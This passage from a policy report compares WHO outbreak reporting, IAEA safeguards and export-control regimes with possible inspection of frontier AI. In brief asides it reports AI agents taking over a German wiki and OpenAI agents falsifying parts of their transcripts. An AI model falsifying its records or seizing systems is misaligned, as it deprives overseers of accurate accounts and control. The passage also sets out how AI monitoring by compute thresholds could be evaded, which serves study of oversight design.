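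A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that a government expects a cost *B* from travel bans if it reports an outbreak. If it stays silent, the outbreak comes to light anyway with probability *q*, and the government then suffers the bans and an extra cost *P* from a larger outbreak and lost trust. A government that cares only about these costs will report if *B* is less than *q(B + P)*, which means

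*q > B / (B + P)*

With *B* = 10 and *P* = 5, a government reports only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 67 per cent. If milder bans from other countries reduced *B* to 5, a 50 per cent chance would be enough. The figures are invented, and the model leaves out the foreign help an honest government may receive and the lives it may save at home. But it explains why WHO cares about both sides of the inequality. Unofficial sources such as ProMED raise *q*, the chance of exposure, and WHO tries to lower *B* by advising against travel bans.

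The second part works less well. A country that goes beyond WHO's advice is supposed to explain its reasons, but WHO can't penalise it. In May 2026, WHO again urged countries not to close their borders, arguing that closures push travellers to unmonitored crossings and make the response harder (*Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). It also thanked Congo and Uganda for their frankness. Besides thanks, WHO can offer a government that reports early little more than experts, supplies and a modest emergency fund.

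WHO generally keeps a government's notification confidential from other states until the event becomes an international emergency or another exception applies. This makes it a little safer to report a doubtful case, but leaves neighbouring countries uninformed while WHO assesses it.

### The American withdrawal and the Pandemic Agreement

WHO lost its largest contributor when the United States withdrew in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. In the intervening year, his administration rejected the 2024 amendments, although the State Department had welcomed them in June 2024 as a way to strengthen global health security. A state that rejects amendments is not bound by them (WHO, 2024).

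American agencies can still warn other countries. In May 2026 the government issued a health alert soon after the Ebola announcement and was among the first to pledge money, but Africa CDC said that early pledges from all donors had fallen from $500 million to $290 million within a week. Warnings from the United States now depend more on its goodwill than on its membership of a common body, much as British access to American AI models does.

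When WHO declared a hantavirus outbreak over in July, Tedros, by contrast, said that it and the year's Ebola and Marburg outbreaks showed there was no alternative to international cooperation, according to Global Issues' *Taking the world's temperature* (2026). But WHO's members had agreed to cooperate long before 2026, and the Ebola outbreak still went unnoticed for months.

Countries may also withhold information because they doubt they will share in the benefits. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would offer countries something in return for sharing. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half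 of it as a donation. An annex on sharing pathogens is meant to set out the details. Negotiators were due to present it in May 2026, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until WHO's members have adopted the annex.

Under a similar bargain for AI, a country or company that provides evidence of a dangerous capability might receive early access to the defences that others build using that evidence. At present, the organisation that shares a warning bears most of the resulting burden.

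### Where the comparison with AI fails

A virus leaves physical traces. Scientists could date the 2026 outbreak to February by comparing the virus's genes in samples from different patients, because it had changed slightly as it passed from person to person. An AI model that can break into computer networks leaves no such evidence until somebody uses it. In early March 2026, no outside laboratory could have found a sample of Claude Mythos Preview to test.

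An outbreak also becomes easier to notice as it grows, and even a poor surveillance system will eventually detect hundreds of unexplained deaths. A capability inside a company may become more dangerous with each training run without producing more visible signs, so unofficial sources are much weaker in AI. They found the German wiki that agents had taken over because the agents had left messages on it, but they could not have found an ability that no agent had used.

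The incentives differ as well. A laboratory that identifies a new virus usually gains by publishing first, and it has no competitor who would profit from the virus. An AI developer may have a commercial reason to keep a capability secret, since an announcement tells its rivals what is possible. If keeping that lead is worth *G*, the condition for reporting becomes

*q > (B + G) / (B + G + P)*

With the earlier figures and *G* = 10, the developer reports only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 80 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without the lead. The true threshold is probably higher, because a company that hides a capability for six months keeps the profit from those months even if the capability is exposed later. *q* is also likely to be lower than for a disease.

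Frontier AI is easier to monitor than disease in one respect. A handful of companies build nearly all frontier models, while WHO depends on thousands of clinics, many of them poor or in war zones. An inspector with access to those companies could cover far more of the danger than one doctor could. A confidential report to the inspector would also preserve most of *G*, because rivals would learn nothing from it.

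## Nuclear inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civil nuclear energy and keep it separate from weapons, has stronger inspection powers than WHO. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and agree to let the agency's inspectors check their nuclear material. The agency calls these checks safeguards. No other central body has a more developed system for detecting a dangerous capability, and the agency has published numerical targets for what its inspectors should detect and how soon.

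### Putting numbers on detection

Inspectors mainly want to know whether a country has diverted nuclear material from civil use to a weapon. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA defined a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Conversion time is how long the country would need to make the material into metal bomb parts. A timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

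| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in fuel from a reactor | Same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

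Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Used reactor fuel takes longer to convert into a bomb because it is intensely radioactive and a country must first separate out the useful material.

Conversion time determines how often inspectors need to visit. A country that wants to cheat will wait until the inspectors leave and then take the material at once, so

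*longest time to detection = interval between inspections + time to analyse the results*

Inspectors can catch the country before it finishes the metal parts only if this total is no longer than the conversion time. Suppose analysis takes a week. If the country takes reactor fuel that needs 90 days to convert, inspectors must come at least every 83 days. If it takes uranium oxide that needs 21 days, they must come at least every 14 days.

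The agency's goals are looser than this, since it only aims for detection times that roughly match conversion times. With monthly visits and a week of analysis, the country would have had its parts for 16 days before anyone noticed the missing oxide. The agency's assumptions are pessimistic in other ways. It assumes the country already has a complete set of secret factories and a tested design, and it leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

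Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take samples. The agency designs the samples for a detection probability of 90 per cent where it wants high assurance and 20 per cent where it accepts low assurance, and it usually limits false alarms to 5 per cent or less. Suppose that a store has 100 containers, each with 2.5 kg of uranium-235. A country would have to empty 10 of them to get a significant quantity. If inspectors open *n* containers at random, they find at least one empty container with a probability of roughly

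*1 − (1 − n/100)¹⁰*

Opening 21 containers is enough for a 90 per cent chance of detection, and opening 3 is enough for a 20 per cent chance. A more careful country could instead take a tenth of the material from every container. Inspectors would then need more precise measurements, since no container would be empty.

Monthly tests at 20 sites make 240 tests a year. Even if false alarms stayed at the 5 per cent limit, there would be about 12 a year, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

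The IAEA kept the same significant quantities and conversion times in its 2022 glossary, although it now plans inspections for each country by working out the ways that country could get a bomb. All the probabilities above apply to material that inspectors know about and do not cover material a country has never declared.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The agency's worst failures involved undeclared activity.

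| Country | Secret work began | Came to light | Years undetected | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | About 9 | A defector, American intelligence, and inspectors with special powers |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | About 3 | Inspectors, with help from American satellites |
| Iran, uranium enrichment | 1985 | August 2002 | About 17 | An exiled opposition group, though Western intelligence may have known earlier |

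Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors visited about twice a year. They found no declared material missing, because Iraq was enriching other uranium in secret. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the agency the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector and satellite pictures helped inspectors find the enrichment equipment, and in June they photographed Iraqi trucks carrying it away. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors had visited for years, but in buildings they had not inspected.

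Iraq also came close to testing the timeliness goals. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection, hoping to have a bomb within months. Inspectors came only every six months, so they might have arrived too late if allied bombing had not ended the project in January 1991.

The agency had its best result in North Korea. In May 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon laboratory, and analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times since 1989. The agency also had American satellite pictures of two sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding waste. When the agency asked to inspect the sites in early 1993, North Korea refused. The Security Council asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.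 Early detection did not stop North Korea from expelling the inspectors in December 2002 and testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

In Iran, an exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, while it was still under construction. Inspectors first visited six months later. Building the plant in secret was not necessarily a breach, because the reporting rule Iran followed at the time required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The stricter rule that replaced it requires information as soon as a government decides to build. Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with undeclared nuclear material, which was a breach.

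Inspectors made the decisive discovery only in North Korea, where they had a recent declaration to compare with physical evidence. But we can't tell from known secret programmes how many governments decided not to start one because they expected inspectors to catch them. Iraq and Iran did most of their work away from inspected material, which suggests that inspections at least made using that material, the easiest route, less attractive.

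### What the Additional Protocol added

Iraq had shown that a country's declaration could be correct but incomplete. In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2 to check that declarations were both correct and complete. Its existing agreements allowed some of the new measures, such as testing for traces of nuclear material at places inspectors already visited. Other measures needed new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997.

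A country that accepts the protocol must tell the agency about its uranium mines, about nuclear research that doesn't use nuclear material, and about making and exporting sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to visit other places to resolve a question, and they can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which are very hard to clean away.

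Of the 190 countries where the agency applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had agreements covering all their nuclear material, and 137 of those also had the protocol in force, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 182, or about 41 per cent. For most of the rest, it could vouch only for declared material. The 41 per cent figure understates how much of the danger the agency covers, because many of the remaining countries have very little nuclear material, although the remaining countries also include Iran.

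Countries that earn the wider conclusion can get less frequent inspections. This is sensible because inspectors have more time to notice a diversion if they know the country has no secret conversion plant. But the protocol is voluntary. Iran applied it provisionally from 2003 to 2006, resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021.

### Iran since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack on June 22, and the agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.

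Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* that inspectors had returned in the autumn to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. In November, Iran cancelled the agreement under which these visits took place. New American and Israeli attacks on February 28, 2026 stopped all inspections. They have since resumed only at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel and was never the main concern.

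The table draws on the IAEA's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and on later news reports.

| What inspectors need to check | Last checked | Gap by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops that make centrifuges | February 2021 | 5 years 9 months |
| Uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent | June 2025 | 17 months |
| The bombed enrichment plants | June 2025 | 17 months |
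| The new plant at Isfahan | Never | 17 months since Iran declared it |
| Undamaged research sites in Tehran | February 2026 at the latest | At least 8 months |
| Bushehr power plant | September 2026 | 2 months |

The agency does not even know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. The uranium matters most. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the attacks began, which contains up to

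*440.9 × 0.6 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235*

or 10.6 significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* similarly gives enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further, and adds that the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), so they have missed about 17 checks.

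Inspectors may not be able to close this gap by returning to Iran. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that four Western governments had warned that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where the material is. If inspectors returned and found 50 kg missing, they would have to work out whether bombs had scattered it or Iran had hidden it.

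Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

In June 2026 Grossi said that a deal between Iran and the United States would let inspectors in, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no such plans, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). By November, Iran was refusing to discuss monitoring while the United States threatened further attacks. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Iran has other reasons to avoid inspection, but a government that expects to be bombed takes a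 risk when it reveals where its uranium is. An AI inspectorate with a map of every large data centre would have to persuade governments that nobody would use the map to choose targets.

### From a finding to a veto

Inspectors report to the director general and can't punish anyone themselves. The director general reports to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find that a country has broken its obligations and report the breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto sanctions.

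The latest Iranian case concerns old activity. Inspectors had detected traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and the Board says Iran has failed to cooperate with the investigation since 2019. In May 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed that three of the sites had been part of a secret nuclear programme until the early 2000s. The Board found Iran in breach 12 days later, on June 12, the day before the bombing.

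The Board then waited 454 days to report Iran to the Security Council. In June 2026 it was still only "ready to take further action", according to the IAEA's resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Some of the delay was probably deliberate, since governments were still negotiating with Iran and could threaten a referral only until they made one. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the Board voted for the referral on September 9 by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted that it was the first referral of Iran in 20 years.

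Grossi addressed the Council on October 27, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions. After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The agency followed much the same procedure both times, but the major powers had become less willing to agree.

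The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. No member could therefore use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism to restore them in September 2025.

The mechanism did not protect the experts meant to monitor the sanctions. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the UN's panel of experts on Iran, whose members the Council had never approved. After a Russian veto ended a similar panel on North Korea in 2024, a group of countries set up their own monitoring team to replace it. Western governments could do the same for Iran. Polycentric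 monitoring can serve as a backup when a central body stops working, although the countries under suspicion will find reports from such monitoring easier to dismiss.

### What AI inspectors could copy

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually start with hardware, because inspectors can count it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training a frontier model takes large, expensive data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. Each type of equipment on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. In this respect, AI should be easier to monitor than nuclear technology.

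Computing power can also serve as a rough equivalent of a significant quantity. Several governments have used or proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations a chip performs in training a model. A developer can estimate how many operations a model will need before training starts, but may not learn what the model can do until much later.

The agency's reasoning about conversion time carries over too. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model to the threshold would take

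*10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) = 29 days*

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Inspectors who wanted to notice an undeclared training run before it finished would have to check the data centre's use about once a month. If the centre had 10,000 chips, they could wait more than nine months.

Some of the agency's practices would be useful even without counting chips. It sets acceptable rates of missed diversions and false alarms in advance, which makes it possible to judge whether inspections are good enough. It also assumes that an inspected country may falsify records or replace real fuel with dummy fuel. AI inspectors would need to be similarly suspicious, given that OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts during the Hugging Face incident.

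The agency also treats a refusal of access as an anomaly that inspectors must resolve, whatever the reason. No such rule applied when the British institute lost access to new American models in September 2026, so nobody had to explain the refusal to an international body.

### Why AI is harder to inspect

Plutonium is measured in kilograms everywhere, and for decades the IAEA has treated 8 kg as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. AI capabilities have no agreed unit, scores on hacking tests vary with the test set-up, and no one has established what score is equivalent to one bomb. Computing power can be measured consistently, but it is only an ingredient of dangerous capabilities and not a measure of the danger itself.

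The same amount of computing power also achieves more over time. If better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability each year, then after three years the 29-day training run would take less than 4 days on the same chips. An inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold and visiting more often, while the number of data centres above the threshold grew. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time for each task, which may need no new hardware. Belfield accepts that the case for inspecting hardware would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

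Nuclear accounting also relies on material being in only one place at a time, so if someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the store is 8 kg short. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so counting the contents of a data centre would not reveal the theft. A developer that deletes a model and its logs may also leave little to find, whereas inspectors found uranium particles in Iran more than 15 years after the suspected work had ended. Inspectors of AI developers would need records that the developer can't alter, and would need to secure them before anything went wrong.

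A defender of the analogy could reasonably reply that, for large training runs, inspectors need the chips only to find out where to look, and testers can then examine the models. But chips doing ordinary commercial work look much like chips training a dangerous model, so inspectors would need to see how a data centre is using its chips as well as what it contains. That access would make companies worry about their secrets and governments worry about espionage.

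The political bargain is harder to copy than the technical methods. The NPT mainly subjects countries without nuclear weapons to inspection. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers accept only voluntary inspections and can withdraw material from them. Two of the five, the United States and China, have most of the leading AI developers. An AI inspectorate with the same exemptions would therefore miss nearly all the frontier models. Removing the exemptions would mean asking both countries to accept more than they ever have for nuclear weapons.

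If it did find a violation in either country and referred the case to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the accused government could veto any response. The IAEA's Board also took 454 days to refer Iran to the Council after finding it in breach, far longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier in hacking.

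## Export controls from the Cold War to AI chips

Export controls aim to stop a country from getting dangerous goods, whereas nuclear inspectors check what it already has. The controls require companies to obtain a government licence before they sell certain items abroad. Each government, rather than an international body, decides whether to license its own companies' sales, so a buyer that one country refuses can try another.

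Since 1949, governments have tried to coordinate export controls by giving each other vetoes, agreeing on common lists, and telling one another about export licences they had refused. These arrangements mostly restrict goods that someone has already recognised as dangerous and listed. They show how quickly governments can align a response, but give little evidence of how anyone would notice a new capability.

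### CoCom and the Soviet propellers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) grew out of talks among Western governments in 1949. It coordinated limits on what the United States and its allies could sell to the Soviet bloc and China until its members dissolved it in 1994. It had at most 17 members and was not based on a treaty. Casey (2023) explains in *Export Controls—International Coordination* that the members kept CoCom's control lists secret, changed them only by unanimous agreement, and wrote the changes into their own laws.

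A member that wanted to sell one of the most sensitive items to the Soviet bloc needed every other member's consent, so each had a veto. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), CoCom was supposed to decide within 18 days, with two more weeks if members could not agree. The United States requested the most exceptions and used its veto most often.

CoCom could veto only the sales that its members submitted. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then reversed its decision because similar presses were available from France, whose exporters had sold theirs without asking CoCom. When the US submitted the Cyril Bath sale, CoCom rejected it because France had never admitted to supplying comparable machines, and the company lost the order despite having followed the rules.

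The most famous violation involved machines for making submarine propellers. A spy ring had warned the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers, so the Soviets looked for machines that could make quieter ones. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold them four milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the machines. Each machine could move along nine axes at once. CoCom's rules prohibited sales of machines with three or more, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that these had two, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

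None of the ministry's inspectors questioned the application. The later dates in the table come from *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account in the agency's journal.

| Date | Event | Time since the sale |
|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Toshiba and Kongsberg agree to the sale | 0 |
| By December 1983 | Two of the four machines are in place in Leningrad | 2 years 8 months |
| Late 1984 | Four more Toshiba machines, from a later sale, are running there | About 3½ years |
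| Early to mid-1986 | The CIA gets its first intelligence, and Japan denies the allegation | About 5 years |
| December 1986 | Japan rejects a second American complaint | 5 years 8 months |
| January 1987 | The United States presents its evidence at a CoCom meeting | 5 years 9 months |
| April 1987 | An American newspaper publishes the story | 6 years |
| May to July 1987 | Japan admits the violation | 6 years 1 to 3 months |

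Japanese and Pentagon officials gave conflicting accounts of the discovery. The Japanese said that a manager at the small trading firm that had arranged the deal demanded money in December 1985 to keep quiet, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom. The Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. No licensing officer or customs inspector noticed anything in either version. If the Japanese version is right, the tip came from an insider, as did some of the best information about Iraq's nuclear programme.

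Persuading Japan to admit the violation took about another year. Japan had based its rejection in December 1986 on information from Toshiba, the company under suspicion. CoCom could not settle the matter because it had about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year and no power to punish anyone. The CIA officer also recalls a Pentagon official arguing that the agency should publish only what it could prove in court. A government that used secret intelligence to accuse an ally's AI company would probably face the same demand.

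Toshiba's sale was part of a wider failure. Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Containment is only as effective as the weakest country's enforcement, and some countries had very few enforcement staff. In 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences and Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom's rules, while the US licensing office had 488 staff. After the scandal, Japan promised to increase its inspectors to 80.

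Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, so nobody knows how much the delay cost. But by the time Japan acted, the machines had been in use for years, and stricter rules could not recover them.

### Wassenaar and the rules outside it

After the Soviet Union collapsed, most of CoCom's members no longer wanted an embargo. In 1996 they and several other countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. It covers conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It has 42 members, not including China, and names no target countries.

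Each member decides on its own licences. No member can veto another's sale, and no formal rule stops a member from approving a sale that another has refused. But members agree on the lists by consensus, so a single member can stop them from growing. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, partly because the members' main meeting is held only once a year. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, other members have looked for ways around its vote. They can't expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for it and expelling Russia would need Russia's consent.

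The Wassenaar Arrangement still works for less controversial goods. In December 2025 its members updated the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

For more contested technologies, like-minded Wassenaar members have adopted similar controls on their own. France restricted quantum computers and advanced chips on February 2, 2024. Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, Australia, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan tightened or updated their rules over the following months, and Norway did so on October 3. This took 244 days, while a single Wassenaar listing can take three years.

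The United States also gave other countries a reason to join. Under a September 2024 rule, American companies can export certain technologies more easily to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS counted 11 countries that had adopted or announced such controls, covering 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all of them. A government gets the benefit once its own rules match, without having to sign a treaty or wait for Russia to agree.

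The EU has taken a similar route. Its 2025 list includes items that EU members supported but the international regimes could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The European Commission adopted the list on September 8 and published it on November 14, after a two-month period for objections. A common list is especially useful in the EU because goods move freely between members. Without one, a company could send an item to a member state that did not control it and export it from there.

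This approach is fast partly because it leaves out the countries that would object. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. National lists can also differ in detail, which especially burdens small companies.

### Sharing refusals in the Australia Group

The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. Governments founded it in 1985, after a UN investigation found that materials for the chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq war had come from several Western countries. It now has 42 member countries plus the EU and is the only one of the four main export-control groups without Russia (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*).

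Members of the Australia Group must have a system for notifying one another of the licences they refuse. Under the group's "no undercut" policy, a member must consult the country that refused a licence before granting one for an essentially identical export. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) define "essentially identical" as the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same recipient.

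Suppose Denmark refuses to let a company sell a fermentation tank to a foreign laboratory because it suspects a weapons programme, and notifies the other members of the Australia Group. If the laboratory then orders a similar tank from a Canadian company, Canada's officials will know about the refusal and must ask Denmark for its reasons, though they can still approve the sale. No central authority has to judge the laboratory, and the group's only permanent staff are a small team in Australia's foreign ministry.

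The rule has two gaps. A laboratory could order through another company, which might not count as the same recipient. The rule also excludes refusals under "catch-all" controls, which let a government block an unlisted item that may be meant for a weapon. Members are only encouraged to share those refusals. Catch-all controls suit new technologies better than the rest of the system does, but they depend on someone already suspecting the buyer and don't help anyone discover that an ordinary-looking product is dangerous.

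| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | At most 17 | 42 | 42 countries and the EU |
| Changes to lists | Unanimous | Unanimous | Unanimous |
| Can one member stop another's sale? | Yes, for the most sensitive goods | No | No, but it must be consulted if it refused the same sale |
| Main weakness | Members could bypass it | One member can block new listings | Covers only sales that match an earlier refusal |

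The Australia Group also requires consensus, but its members reach it more often than those of the other regimes, probably because they are more alike. Between meetings they sometimes use a silence procedure, under which a change passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Even so, Brockmann notes that there has been no major reform in ten years, and that precise controls are hard to write while a technology's characteristics are still changing.

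AI companies could copy the no-undercut rule without creating a new institution. If one company banned a customer who seemed to be designing a pathogen, it could warn the others, which would ask for its reasons before accepting the same customer. As with the laboratory, the customer might come back under another name. The companies would also need to avoid spreading false accusations.

### Eleven months to match one rule

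On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. It could not control the machines alone, because five companies make 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chip-making equipment and only three of them, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American. Tokyo Electron is Japanese and ASML is Dutch. ASML has about 83 per cent of the market for lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns onto silicon.

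| Date | Step | Days after the US rules |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | The United States announces its rules | 0 |
| By January 31, 2023 | A US official acknowledges a deal with Japan and the Netherlands | 116 |
| March 8, 2023 | The Dutch government announces its plans | 152 |
| By March 31, 2023 | Japan announces its plans | 175 |
| July 23, 2023 | Japan's rules take effect | 289 |
| September 1, 2023 | The Dutch rules take effect | 329 |

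The three governments reached a deal within four months, although they may have started talking before October. Japan then needed nearly six more months to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands seven. The governments took longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier in hacking, even though they were friendly and were dealing with five known companies and machines that are difficult to hide.

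They were much faster the next time. The United States expanded its controls on September 6, 2024, the Netherlands on September 7 and Japan on September 8, according to CSIS. Those two days don't include any earlier negotiations, and the rules did not cover exactly the same goods. But coordinating before the announcement gave buyers far less time to exploit differences between the countries' controls. Governments that want to restrict a dangerous AI model together could likewise agree in advance on what each would do.

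### What China bought in the meantime

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gives sales figures from all five equipment makers. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, up 66 per cent from about $23 billion in 2022. The committee favours stricter controls.

ASML's sales rose especially fast. The table gives China's share of the lithography machines ASML sold, by number of machines.

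| Type | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines, the most advanced type China could buy | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Older "dry" machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Most of the period between the American and Dutch rules was in 2023. China's share of ASML's system sales by value rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. Chinese companies had known since March that Dutch restrictions were coming, which gave them good reason to hurry.

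These figures don't prove that the delay caused the increase. ASML was also delivering older orders, and China was building many factories for less advanced chips. Sales of dry machines, which are of little use for advanced chips, rose as well.

The evidence on individual machine models is stronger. Orders for two of ASML's better immersion machines fell to zero after the Dutch government restricted them in late 2023. Orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Most Chinese companies could still buy it legally, and it can make fairly advanced chips, though less efficiently. Matching the American rules had an effect, but buyers moved to the best machine still available.

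The mismatch continued after September 2023 because the three countries treated individual customers differently. American companies usually need a licence to sell controlled equipment to Chinese firms on Washington's restricted lists, while ASML and Tokyo Electron in most cases do not.

| Seller | 2024 sales to Chinese firms already on US restricted lists |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together | $786 million |
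| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | $2.98 billion |

The two foreign companies therefore made about 84 per cent of these sales. The three American companies' sales to restricted firms had fallen by 56 per cent since 2022, or roughly $1 billion. The foreign companies' sales had more than tripled, an increase of at least $2.8 billion. Part of the rise came from Washington adding firms to its lists, because any sales to those firms then started to count. The committee did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

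American rules also had gaps. The Commerce Department approved 110 of one company's 196 applications to sell to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, or its restricted affiliates, and denied only 22. The approved items were probably for less advanced chips. Washington also added firms to its restricted lists more slowly than China could find other buyers to replace them. Lam's sales to firms already on the lists fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024, but its sales to all firms that would be on the lists by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion over the same period.

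The committee wants to ban sales to the whole of China instead of just to named firms. If allies refuse to follow, it would use the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington block a foreign company's exports if they depend on American technology. This would almost eliminate the delay by making one government the centre of the system. Casey cites a former US official who said some allies resent the rule, while others are glad that Washington does what they lack the legal power or political support to do themselves.

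The controls seem to have had some effect, even though they were late and uneven. The committee reports that China's capacity to make advanced processors has grown little. The US government estimated that the Chinese company Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, although another analysis put the figure at 800,000. American companies were expected to produce and deploy more than 14 million in the United States alone. Chip-making machines also need spare parts and servicing, so a supplier keeps some control after the sale, unlike the developer of an open-weight model.

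### Smuggled chips and changing American rules

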